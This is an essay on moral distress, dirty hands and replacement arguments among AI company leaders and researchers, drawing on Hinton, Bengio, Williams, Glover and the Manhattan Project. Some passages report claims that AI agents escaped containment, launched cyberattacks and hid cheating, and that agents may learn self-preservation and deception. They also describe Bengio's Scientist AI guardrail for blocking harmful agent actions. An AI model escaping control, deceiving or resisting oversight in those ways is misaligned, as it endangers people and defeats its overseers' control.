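# Moral distress among the leaders and researchers of frontier AI companies

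## What moral distress is and when it applies to people in charge

Moral distress is the strain people feel when they believe they know the right course of action but something prevents them from taking it. The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term in 1984 to describe the working lives of nurses, and researchers have since applied it to physicians, pharmacists, social workers, chaplains and military surgeons. A similar strain has become public in the artificial intelligence industry, where many of the people who run and staff the leading companies say that the systems they build could do catastrophic harm. Some of them continue building, while others have tried to slow the work, organised with colleagues or resigned. A quotation cannot prove that its speaker is distressed, but the concept is still useful because it directs attention to what speakers think ought to happen and what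 they say is preventing it, both of which an outsider can examine.

### A judgement and a constraint

Jameton defined moral distress as arising when a person sees what ought to be done, but "institutional constraints make it nearly impossible" to do it (quoted in Brown and Solbakk, *Moral distress*, 2026). The standard example is a nurse who believes that aggressive treatment is causing a dying patient needless suffering, but who has no authority to overrule the physician who ordered it. Jameton's other constraints were also institutional, such as hospital policies and shortages of staff and time.

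Jameton distinguished moral distress from moral uncertainty, in which a person does not know which principles apply or even what the moral problem is, and from moral dilemmas, in which two clear principles demand incompatible actions. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues, 2025) describes why he made the distinction. Jameton thought that talk of dilemmas had a "softening" effect, because it made the trouble look like a hard question in the nurse's mind and drew criticism away from the hospital. Talk of distress let the nurse say outright that something wrong had happened and that other people had caused it.

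Later writers loosened the second part of the definition. Epstein and Delgado, in *Understanding and Addressing Moral Distress*, add internal constraints such as self-doubt, anxiety about creating conflict and fear of losing one's job to the external ones. Campbell, Ulrich and Grady (2016), in *A Broader Understanding of Moral Distress*, dropped the constraint altogether. They argue from six cases that the older definition excludes. In one, a newly qualified surgeon who keeps receiving the most complicated patients worries that he is harming them and does not know what he ought to do. In another, a psychiatrist persuades a reluctant patient to take a medication, and she kills herself with an overdose of it. He reviews the case and concludes that he acted correctly, but feels terrible. In a third, a nurse has done everything she can to get a dying man out of a research study and still feels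 tainted by her part in it. On this account, all of these people feel morally compromised. Campbell and colleagues therefore define moral distress as one or more "negative self-directed emotions or attitudes" that people have because they believe they are involved in something morally undesirable.

This definition may cover nearly everything. Campbell and colleagues raised the problem themselves, quoting an earlier warning against definitions so broad as to be "diagnostically and analytically meaningless". Wocial (2016), in *A Misunderstanding of Moral Distress*, replied that their definition has this flaw because it reduces moral distress to feeling bad about being in a bad situation. She also argued that the existing definition already covers the young surgeon, whose self-doubt is an internal constraint, and that a patient's bad outcome is not a moral failing of the psychiatrist. Campbell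 and colleagues had already answered the objection about breadth by saying that researchers can always pick out one type of distress and study that. Brown and Solbakk accept this as a reply to the practical objection but think it does not answer a deeper one. For them, moral distress is the experience of a moral "I must" colliding with an "I can't", so a definition that leaves out the "I can't" no longer describes it.

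Fourie, in the *AMA Journal of Ethics* column *In the Literature* (2017), recognises both kinds of case but calls the first "constraint-distress" and the second "uncertainty-distress". The distinction matters a good deal for AI because the harm that people fear most has not happened and its probability is disputed. A researcher who is convinced that a project should stop, but cannot stop it, is in Jameton's position. A researcher who thinks the project has some chance of ending in disaster, but does not know whether that chance is high enough to justify stopping, is in the young surgeon's position. Both may be distressed, but only the first can name an obstacle to doing what they think is right. The narrow definition is therefore more informative, and "moral distress" without qualification is best reserved for constraint-distress.

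One amendment to the narrow definition is persuasive. Jameton wrote that the nurse *knows* what is right. Brown and Solbakk point out that a mistaken conviction feels the same as a correct one, so they refer instead to what the person *believes* is right. Under this definition, an observer who thinks that fears of an AI catastrophe are nonsense can still accept that someone who holds them is morally distressed.

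### What an episode leaves behind

Moral distress tends to outlast the episode that caused it. What remains is called moral residue, which Epstein and Delgado describe as a wound from having acted against one's own values. *Moral Distress, Moral Residue, and the Crescendo Effect* (Epstein and Hamric, 2009) models how this residue builds up. In the model, distress rises while a bad situation unfolds and falls steeply once it ends, but not to zero. The next episode starts from what remains and adds to it, so the residue slowly grows with repeated episodes.

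Epstein and Delgado illustrate the model with the case of an 82-year-old nursing home resident with dementia who kicks and punches the people caring for him. The nurses are sure that he needs some sedation, but his wife refuses it, and the doctors, who see him only briefly, play the problem down. The nurses' distress grows for weeks, then mostly fades when the man has a stroke and goes to hospital. They are left with the knowledge that they spoke up and nobody acted. When a similar patient arrives, they think "here we go again", and their new distress has less to do with that patient than with all the earlier ones.

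In the model, people may go numb and stop noticing the moral side of their work, object more and more forcefully, or burn out, and some of those who burn out leave. The evidence for the crescendo is modest. Epstein and Delgado call the model preliminary, and while two studies found that distress rises with years of experience, another did not. A more recent paper, *Adverse Moral Selection*, points out that this literature follows individuals and does not explain how accumulating residue affects a workforce. That gap matters at any company where the most troubled employees are also the most likely to resign. If the crescendo occurs outside hospitals, one would expect it where staff repeatedly face the same contested decision, as they do at a company that releases a more powerful AI model every few months.

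### Moral injury and dirty hands

Writers often confuse two other concepts with moral distress. One is moral injury, which is lasting harm from having done, allowed or witnessed something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. The concept comes from work with soldiers, and its two main versions differ over who did the wrong. Shay (2014), in *Moral Injury*, drew on twenty years as a psychiatrist to Vietnam veterans and defined it as a betrayal of what is right, by someone with legitimate authority, in a high-stakes situation. In *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (Litz, Stein and colleagues, 2009), the wrongdoer is usually the injured person. Shay illustrates the first version with a Marine who obeys an order to leave a wounded friend behind, and the second with a Marine sniper who shoots an enemy sniper who had a baby strapped to his chest. The Marine sniper believed that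 the rules of engagement permitted the shot and that his duty to his comrades required it, but Shay expects him to live with the memory for the rest of his life.

Litz and colleagues assembled evidence that such harm is distinct from the effects of danger. In one study they cite, Vietnam veterans who had killed but seen only light combat had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than veterans who had seen heavy combat without killing anyone. The relationship between moral injury and moral distress is less settled. VanderWeele and colleagues put the two on one spectrum and call moral injury *persistent* moral distress, but this depends on their very broad definition of distress. On Jameton's narrower definition, a person can have one without the other. The sniper did what he believed was right and nothing prevented him, so he may be morally injured without having been distressed in Jameton's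 sense.

Employees can suffer the betrayal Shay describes when executives promise one thing and do another, but their chief executive is more likely to inflict that betrayal than to suffer it.

The older idea of "dirty hands" fits people at the top better. It describes a person in power who does wrong in order to do what seems best overall, and who remains guilty of the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* traces the tradition back to Machiavelli. The political theorist Michael Walzer gave it its present name in 1973, after the title of a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. Walzer's examples in *Political Action* are a candidate who makes a corrupt bargain with a ward boss to win an election worth winning, and a leader who orders the torture of a prisoner to find hidden bombs. Guilt is essential to the idea. A good politician in this position will feel guilty,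 and Walzer adds, "That is what it means to have dirty hands" (quoted in Tillyris's *Dirty Hands and Suffering*).

The nurse in moral distress sees the right course but is prevented from taking it, whereas Walzer's politician is free to act and chooses a wrong because every alternative looks worse. An executive who says "I had no choice" is claiming to be in the nurse's position. One who says "I chose this, it may be wrong, and I will answer for it" is claiming to be in the politician's, and bears much more responsibility.

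### Putting a number on it

Health researchers measure moral distress with questionnaires. A widely used one is the Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals, or MMD-HP, which Epstein, Whitehead and colleagues introduced in *Enhancing Understanding of Moral Distress* in 2019 as a revision of an earlier scale. It lists 27 situations. For each, respondents rate how often they meet it, from 0 (never) to 4 (very frequently), and how much it distresses them, again from 0 to 4. The score for the item is the product of the two numbers, and the total is the sum over all items:

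total = (frequency₁ × intensity₁) + … + (frequency₂₇ × intensity₂₇)

One item concerns being unable to give the best care because administrators are pressing staff to cut costs. A nurse who encounters this fairly often (3) and finds it very distressing (4) scores 3 × 4 = 12 out of a possible 16. A nurse who finds it just as distressing but rarely encounters it scores 4 (1 × 4), as does one who encounters it constantly but is barely distressed by it (4 × 1). The maximum total for all 27 items is 27 × 16 = 432.

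Real totals are far lower. In *Characterizing Moral Injury and Distress in US Military Surgeons*, surgeons who had served close to the front in Afghanistan and Iraq averaged 104.1, and their scores ranged from 37 to 179. Their median for the cost-cutting item was 7.5. It is hard to say whether 104 is high because, as *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons* notes, no benchmark separates high scores from low ones. Researchers can only compare a score with others from the same study population.

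An AI company could not use the MMD-HP unchanged, because its items describe patients, families and treatment teams. The items could in principle be rewritten, and *Moral distress measurement in animal care workers* reviews scales for a group whose patients are not human. The scoring would be a bigger problem than the wording, because it multiplies distress by frequency, which suits wrongs that recur on a ward. An engineer who dreads a single catastrophe that has not yet occurred would have to enter 0 for frequency, so the item would score 0 however great the dread. Most of what is publicly known about distress among AI staff comes from sources such as interview studies, essays and resignation letters, which yield no comparable score.

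### Can a chief executive be constrained?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Work on a new model begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns from vast amounts of data. Further training shapes how it responds to instructions. The company then tests the model and decides whether to release it to outside users. Companies have also published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they must have in place before they train or release more capable models. Anyone with authority over these steps can stop at several points, for example by declining to begin a pretraining run or by not releasing a finished model.

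The nursing concept is difficult to apply to chief executives because they can order an end to a training run they think should stop, while a nurse has no such authority over a treatment. Yet they often describe themselves as constrained. In September 2026, as Umoh reported in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that companies must slow the advance of their most powerful models so that safety work can catch up, but he proposed limits that depend on the whole industry acting together. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar case for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains without stopping development.

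Whether a leader resembles Jameton's nurse depends on what exactly the leader believes is right. A leader who believes "my company should stop" can act on that belief, at least until a board or a court intervenes, and the obstacle is what the leader would lose by doing so. A leader who believes "all the companies should slow down together" cannot bring that about alone, and this obstacle is as real as the physician's authority over the nurse. But the leader can still decide what to do while the other companies refuse. A leader who keeps building has made that decision, and at that point begins to resemble Walzer's politician instead of Jameton's nurse.

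The pressures that leaders cite do not all work in the same way. Competition affects whether a halt would do any good, since a rival may carry on. It therefore supports the replacement argument for continuing, which is that someone less careful would otherwise do the work. That argument may give leaders a good reason to continue, but competition does not physically or legally prevent a company from halting.

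Investors come closer to being a barrier, because they can withhold the money that training requires and, in some companies, help to remove the person who gives the order. But founders choose their investors and negotiate the terms, so a founder who now feels constrained by them helped to create that constraint. This differs from the position of a nurse, who chose her job but did not design the hospital. Rival states are the hardest case, because no executive controls what a foreign government builds. Someone whose goal is that nobody should build a dangerous system therefore faces a limit that no corporate decision can remove. Brown and Solbakk call such limits "human constraints", which come from the finite power of any person and which no institutional reform would lift. But a foreign programme still does not oblige an American company to begin its next training run.

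Brown and Solbakk would disagree with part of this analysis. They hold that people can be morally distressed without facing a real obstacle, as long as they *experience* an inability to act, and they explicitly include someone who cannot tolerate the risk of losing a job. They compare moral distress with fear, which can be genuine without a real threat. On this view, a chief executive who sincerely feels unable to stop would be morally distressed, even if outsiders reject the excuse. That seems right as an account of the feeling, but a leader may be in real anguish and still be free to act otherwise. Critics have made a similar point even about nurses. Morley (2018), in *What is "moral distress" in nursing?*, notes that some within the field have opposed the claim that nurses are "not free to be moral".

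*The moral significance of moral distress* explains that Jameton originally treated distress as a symptom of moral failure in an institution, such as a hospital that keeps its staff from acting well. Leaders who feel this distress are partly at fault for that failure, because they direct the institution.

The closest research on people in charge concerns managers in health and social care. A scoping review, *Care leaders' moral distress in older adult care*, found that studies of these leaders define moral distress in different ways but keep institutional constraint at its core, and that nearly all the definitions trace back to Jameton. Researchers in this field evidently accept that someone can manage staff and still be constrained. But care home managers usually answer to owners, funders and inspectors, so the finding applies well to the head of a safety team at an AI company, who also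 has superiors, and poorly to a founder with a compliant board.

### Leaving, speaking and the cost of either

In the economist Albert Hirschman's standard account, people who think an institution is going wrong can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Umoh writes that for AI staff, staying offers access and influence, while leaving brings the freedom to speak in public. In either case, the longer someone has worked on a system they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from an attempt at absolution. Epstein and Hamric's numbed clinicians choose neither exit nor voice, since they stay but no longer object. A chief executive has few superiors to complain to, so voice means appealing to governments, rivals and the public, and exit hands the company to a successor who may worry less. Umoh concludes that for those at the top, the dilemma becomes whether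 to slow down rather than whether to stay.

Four questions make it possible to compare an engineer who resigns with an executive who carries on.

1. What wrong did the person fear? Human extinction, a broken promise about safety and the release of an untested product are different fears, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.
2. What constraint did the person name? The answer may be a superior, a contract or a competitor, and it may turn out to be a reason for going on that the person has accepted.
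3. What did the person do? Exit and voice are the main possibilities, along with slowing the work and continuing as before.
4. What did it cost? Money, position and friendships are all prices that an outsider can sometimes verify. A warning that costs its speaker nothing is weak evidence that the speaker means it, though it may still be true.

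## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on regret and the claim that someone else would have built it

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped to develop deep learning, in which networks of simple units learn from large amounts of data. Today's AI models are built on this technique. The two men shared the 2018 Turing Award, among the highest honours in computer science, with Yann LeCun. In 2023 both began warning the public about where the technology was heading, and both spoke of regret or doubt about their part in it. Hinton took some comfort in the thought that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. People who build frontier models today use a stronger version of the same reasoning.

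### Hinton's "normal excuse"

Hinton had worked part-time at Google for a decade when he resigned in the spring of 2023, at the age of 75. In an interview published by the New York Times on 1 May, he said that a part of him now regretted his life's work. He found it hard to see how anyone could keep "bad actors from using it for bad things" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He had once thought that machines would not become more intelligent than people for at least 30 to 50 years, but he no longer thought so. According to *Geoffrey Hinton* in The Week, he also expected AI to replace workers such as translators and personal assistants. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

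Hinton signed neither of the two open letters about the risks of AI that circulated that spring because, he said, he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public while he still worked for one. CNN reported that he said he had left to speak freely, not to attack Google. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, replied that it remained committed to "a responsible approach to AI". Hinton's job had only kept him from speaking, so resigning removed the obstacle completely. He probably gave up little by resigning at that stage of his career, so it is weaker evidence of conviction than the same step by a young engineer would be.

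Someone who justifies an act claims that it was right, while someone who excuses it accepts that it may have been wrong and asks for less blame. Hinton offered the thought that someone else would have built it as a consolation, which puts it closer to an excuse. In October 2024, when he won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics, he told reporters that his regret was different from the kind people feel after doing something they knew they should not do. He said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but he worried that systems more intelligent than people might eventually take control. On that account, he was not morally distressed while he did the research, at least in the narrow sense, because he did not yet believe that he ought to stop.

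Hinton now supports regulation. Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that in October 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined some 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international AI regulator and public disclosure of AI breaches.

### Bengio's change of course

In 2023 Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal and did not work at a frontier company. In March he signed a letter, which Hinton had not signed, calling for a six-month moratorium on advanced AI research. Another Fortune article (2023) reported that he told the Financial Times in May that the competition between the companies was "unhealthy" and was becoming "a vicious circle". At the end of May he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

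Bengio gave his fullest account of the change three years later, in an open letter to AI researchers titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He wrote that he had long played down the arguments of colleagues who thought the field was building something unsafe. He could not face the possibility that his work might do harm, so he believed "what I needed to believe" in order to continue. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time. The release of ChatGPT changed his mind. It showed him that the field had come much further than he had assumed towards capable systems that nobody knows how to control, and he decided to devote his life to reducing the danger. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened much earlier to the people who warned them.

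The nurse in Jameton's example has already judged that the treatment is wrong, and moral distress requires such a judgement. Bengio says that love of his work kept him from reaching one, and a researcher in that position would not feel moral distress. Public statements of worry therefore come from a biased sample of the people who have reason to worry, because those who have talked themselves out of worrying do not make such statements.

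After 2023 Bengio moved his research to safety. He chaired the International AI Safety Report, an evidence assessment that some thirty governments support, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal. Its central idea is what he calls Scientist AI. Most companies want to build agents, which are systems that pursue goals by taking actions. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) argued that agents may learn to preserve themselves and to deceive people. He proposed training a system that has no goals in the world and tries only to understand it. Such a system could act as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate how likely the action is to cause harm, and the operator would block the action if that probability exceeded a set threshold.

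The obvious practical objection was that customers want agents. Bengio said in Rob Wiblin's interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* that he had extended the design so the honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics reply that the guarantees may not hold in practice, and that LawZero may arrive too late to matter because frontier models advance so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio is more hopeful than he was in 2023. In October 2026 he wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work, and that he had never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control.

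Bengio's view of the frontier companies has become harsher over the same period. On 23 September 2026, he told the UN Security Council that companies' agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He said the companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He was still saying much the same two months later in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, whose title quotes him.

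### The argument in steps

Hinton's excuse concerns work already done. People who are deciding whether to begin or continue need a version that looks forward:

1. Someone will build the dangerous system whether or not I take part.
2. If I stay out, the people who build it will be less careful than I am.
3. My taking part will therefore make the outcome safer than it would otherwise be.
4. What I ought to do depends on the difference I make to the outcome.
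5. So I may take part, and perhaps I must.

Hinton needed only the first step, which supports only the modest conclusion that his work changed nothing. That conclusion would excuse a reckless person as well as a careful one. Company leaders also depend on the second and third steps. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) describes their position as being that they cannot stop AI development but can "race more safely than the competition". Anthropic calls its version a "race to the top", in which a careful leader pushes rivals to match its standards.

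A small model makes plain what the argument needs:

risk if I join = risk if I abstain − reduction from my influence + increase from a faster race

Joining makes the world safer only if it lowers the risk by more than it raises it. In the first of two examples with invented numbers, a careful founder believes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% if she never starts a company. If she starts one, rivals will copy its safety methods, which lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, but its products will also spur those rivals to move faster, which raises the risk by 2 points.

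20 − 5 + 2 = 17

Joining helps in the first example. In the second, commercial pressure leaves her less room for safety work, so her influence is worth only 2 points. Her success also attracts so much investment and so many new competitors that the faster race adds 6.

20 − 2 + 6 = 24

Now joining harms, although the founder is exactly as careful and well-meaning as before.

Nobody can measure either quantity well, and the person estimating them usually gains from one answer. A founder who joins gets interesting work, status and perhaps a fortune. In the first example, the conclusion is wrong if she overrates her influence by only 4 points, because 20 − 1 + 2 = 21. Bengio's account of motivated reasoning is the best reason to expect errors in that direction. He says he had no shares in a frontier company to protect, and that his love of his research was enough to bias him.

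The model also treats abstaining as doing nothing, but a person can refuse in public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks it obvious that people who quit the major companies while raising the alarm have an effect. Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, offers some evidence for this. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, according to Antonin, his announcement drew more than 115 million views and lawmakers began calling for regulation. If a public refusal by the founder in the first example would lower the risk by 4 points, to 16%, refusing would be better than joining, which leaves the risk at 17%. A fair model would compare the most useful way of joining with the most useful way of staying out.

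This reasoning creates another problem when several people use it at once. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complains in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the polished and the crude cases for racing both say that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do. Any company or country can put itself in the place of "we". Buterin compares such reasoning to a weapon that works equally well in anyone's hands.

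Suppose two companies each regard the other as careless. To use invented numbers, each puts the risk at 5% if neither races, 10% if it races alone, 17% if both race, and 20% if only the other races. Each would then rather race if its rival is racing (17% against 20%) and stay out if its rival stays out (5% against 10%). Both race, and end at 17% by their own estimates, only because neither trusts the other to stop. Leaders in this position can build at full speed and ask for an industry-wide slowdown without contradicting themselves, so doing both does not by itself prove hypocrisy. It does create an obligation, and Soares argues that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence takes on an even greater one to do everything possible to "change the circumstances".

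### Williams's chemist and Glover's bandits

Philosophers have mostly disputed the fourth step, that what I ought to do depends on the difference I make. Bernard Williams attacked it in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, his half of a 1973 book with J. J. C. Smart. His character George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. He is in poor health, and his wife's job is putting a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will not go away if George refuses, and that the post will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would pursue the research more zealously. He admits that this is partly why he wants George.

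A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, would say George should obviously take the job, because his family gains and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer for George, but he was more troubled by how easy utilitarianism made the choice. The theory makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George must therefore plan around what the zealous chemist would do, even if that means spending his days on work he has built his life around opposing. Williams said George would lose his integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and the convictions they come from.

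Defenders of the frontier companies can reasonably reply that George's refusal only speeds up one laboratory, whereas the companies believe their own refusal might cost everyone's life. A second example from Williams gives them some support. Jim, a traveller in South America, meets a captain who is about to have twenty people shot but offers to release nineteen if Jim kills the other one. Williams thought Jim probably should. High stakes can therefore outweigh integrity, and the stakes in AI are as high as they can be.

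But Jim knows what the captain will do, because the men are lined up against a wall, while the founder of an AI company is guessing what rivals will do years from now. Jim also had no part in creating the situation, whereas a new company helps to create the race it cites as its reason for existing. Williams had described this pattern a year earlier, in *Morality*. If people may always do the least bad thing that will prevent something worse, each pre-emptive act gives others a reason for the next one, and the escalation may leave everyone worse off by the utilitarian's own standard than if nobody had started.

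Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to counting consequences. His 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* also considers a scientist who takes a job in chemical and biological warfare, and it separates two thoughts that people often confuse. One is that my contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers it with a story about a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. They later develop scruples, and each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a difference that any villager could notice, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that harms too small to perceive still count, and that each bandit remains responsible for a share of the total.

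An engineer at a company with thousands of employees may feel that one person's work does not speed up the race. On Glover's reasoning, it does so by a small amount, which still counts. An engineer who claims to be too small a part of the company to accelerate anything also cannot consistently claim to make it safer, unless there is some special reason why one person has more influence over safety than over speed. Working on a small safety team may be such a reason, but working on pretraining probably is not.

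The other thought, which Hinton voiced, is that someone else will do it anyway. Glover saw that a person who cares only about consequences cannot dismiss this when it is true. Such a person can object only by pointing to side effects, such as the example a refusal sets for colleagues. Glover contrasted this outlook with the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's statement in his Nobel lecture that a person may let lies into the world, but not through himself. Someone who follows this principle avoids complicity, even though the lie will still harm other people.

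### The comparison with the Manhattan Project

When people used to ask Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and say that if something is "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. He had stopped saying this by his 2023 interview with the New York Times. Others still make the comparison. *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) reports the view of Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, that some chief executives are beginning to feel they are losing control over what they made. CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety* quotes Bengio as saying he would develop safe AI "like a Manhattan project", though for the benefit of the whole world and not for war.

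The bomb project also began with a replacement argument. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible. Szilard greatly feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the project because he shared that fear and thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one.

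Rotblat is the clearest case of someone who checked whether the premise still held. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, which had been his reason for being at Los Alamos. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that security officers had suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and that he had to keep his reasons for leaving from his colleagues. He wrote that many of those who stayed were curious to see whether the theory would work, some argued that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. His departure did not noticeably slow the project, which tested a bomb seven months later.

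In July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. The petition went through the military officials who ran the project, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

Oppenheimer stayed and had more access than either of them. In June 1945 he sat on a scientific panel that told the government it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use of the atomic bomb. After the war he chaired the main committee of scientists advising on atomic weapons, and in 1949 that committee opposed a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work on it to go ahead a few months later, and in 1954 the government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance. This record should discourage anyone who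 stays in order to have influence, because the government followed his advice when he endorsed what it was already inclined to do and overruled him when he opposed the hydrogen bomb.

The comparison is a poor guide to judging AI leaders, mainly because they have more authority than Oppenheimer did. He worked for the army in wartime and could not have cancelled the bomb, whereas a chief executive can cancel a training run. Rotblat's premise also had a clear test, which was whether one enemy had stopped its programme. AI leaders cite competition from several companies and at least one rival state, and it is hard to say what discovery would show that the race was over. Someone who relies on the replacement argument should be able to name the evidence that would make them leave, as Rotblat could.

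The dangers differ too. An atomic bomb destroys a city when somebody decides to use it, while the main fear about advanced AI is that it will act in ways nobody decided on. Los Alamos faced one such risk, that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but physicists there calculated before the first test that it could not. AI companies have no equivalent calculation. However, their staff can resign publicly, which Rotblat could not do.

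### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026, Bengio asked them to use this freedom in a letter addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He wrote that he was not passing judgement on those who stay, and he granted that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that if they truly put safety first, it was time to leave.

One of Bengio's reasons is that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He accepts that shareholders, profit and competition constrain chief executives, but he rejects their conclusions that America must reach recursive self-improvement before China and that each company must reach it before the others. He argues that no company and neither country is ready to build such AI safely, so it does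 not matter much who gets there first. He also does not expect governments to regulate in time. He quotes Coxon's description of former colleagues who accept that the race is happening and concentrate on making their own part of it as safe as they can. Bengio wants those people to see that they have a choice, and he suggests joining LawZero or similar groups, which lack time and "people like you".

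That offer gives him an interest in the answer, because he is recruiting for his own organisation. LawZero also faces a version of the problem he describes. If its design is more capable as well as more honest, which Bengio has said is possible, other companies may copy the capability and leave out the safeguards. He writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, that would also count against his own research. He would have a stronger case if he claimed instead that LawZero reduces the danger more than it adds to the race.

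The closest thing to an answer from someone who stayed is a statement that Evan Hubinger made in response to Coxon a month before the letter. Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that works on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. In the statement, which Antonin quotes, he agreed with Coxon that AI could kill all humans and put the probability above 10% within a decade. He said that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger thus accepts most of Bengio's description of the danger. They still differ on whether a careful person lowers the risk by staying, and Hubinger's statement shows how little certainty supports a decision to stay.

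Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did the opposite of what Bengio advised and joined Anthropic. Carlsmith (2025) explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of its model, Claude. This job affects how a model behaves much more directly than how fast the company can build the next one. In terms of the risk model, such a job has the best chance of reducing risk by more than it adds. A weakness of Bengio's letter is that its general call to leave treats such a job the same as one in pretraining.

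The most developed case for staying comes from an outsider, the essayist Scott Alexander. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) coined that abbreviation for the view that the only ethical course is to "stop unilaterally" and "raise awareness". He would prefer a global pause but thinks the world probably won't get one, so he wants a fallback in which companies that take alignment seriously are in the lead. Those companies would agree to pause for as long as their joint lead allowed, perhaps two months or six. They would use the time for alignment research, helped by AI on the brink of superintelligence, and release the result just before less careful rivals caught up. If the careful people have all resigned by then, someone else will have the lead. Mowshowitz, who rejects most of the essay, agrees that a global pause is the best plan but will probably not happen, and that much of the hope of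 a good outcome therefore rests on the fallback. He calls this Alexander's strongest point, but does not accept that calls to quit wreck the fallback. He thinks extreme calls could damage it, but he expects, without being sure, that reasonable ones would help it on balance.

In a later exchange Alexander compared staying to voting for the lesser of two bad parties and to serving in the Ukrainian army, which nobody would ask good people to desert because war is evil. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, replied with other comparisons. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too. The examples differ in whether the newcomer adds to the danger. One of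 the two parties will govern anyway, so voting for the less bad one adds no new threat, but the citizens' militia does. An employee who fills a vacancy is closer to the voter, as George was, while someone who founds a company is closer to the militia.

Alexander's plan also assumes that careful insiders will still have influence at the decisive moment. OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in October 2026 gives some reason to doubt this. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had acted within the working norms of the time and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Theirs is one side of a dispute, but an employer can end an employee's influence at any time, and the case for staying has to allow for that.

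A temporary pause is an alternative to staying or stopping for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company halt its capability research, move the staff to alignment and existing products, and resume if its rivals do not follow. In the two-company example above, this would let one company find out whether the other would also prefer 5% to 17%, though the company that paused would lose some of its lead. Irving does not claim that this would be easy, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause had worked. The option is also open mainly to the people who run companies, since an engineer who resigns to see whether others will follow cannot count on getting the job back if they do not.

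## OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman and the safety departures that followed

A company's directors, unlike its engineers, can order it to stop. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

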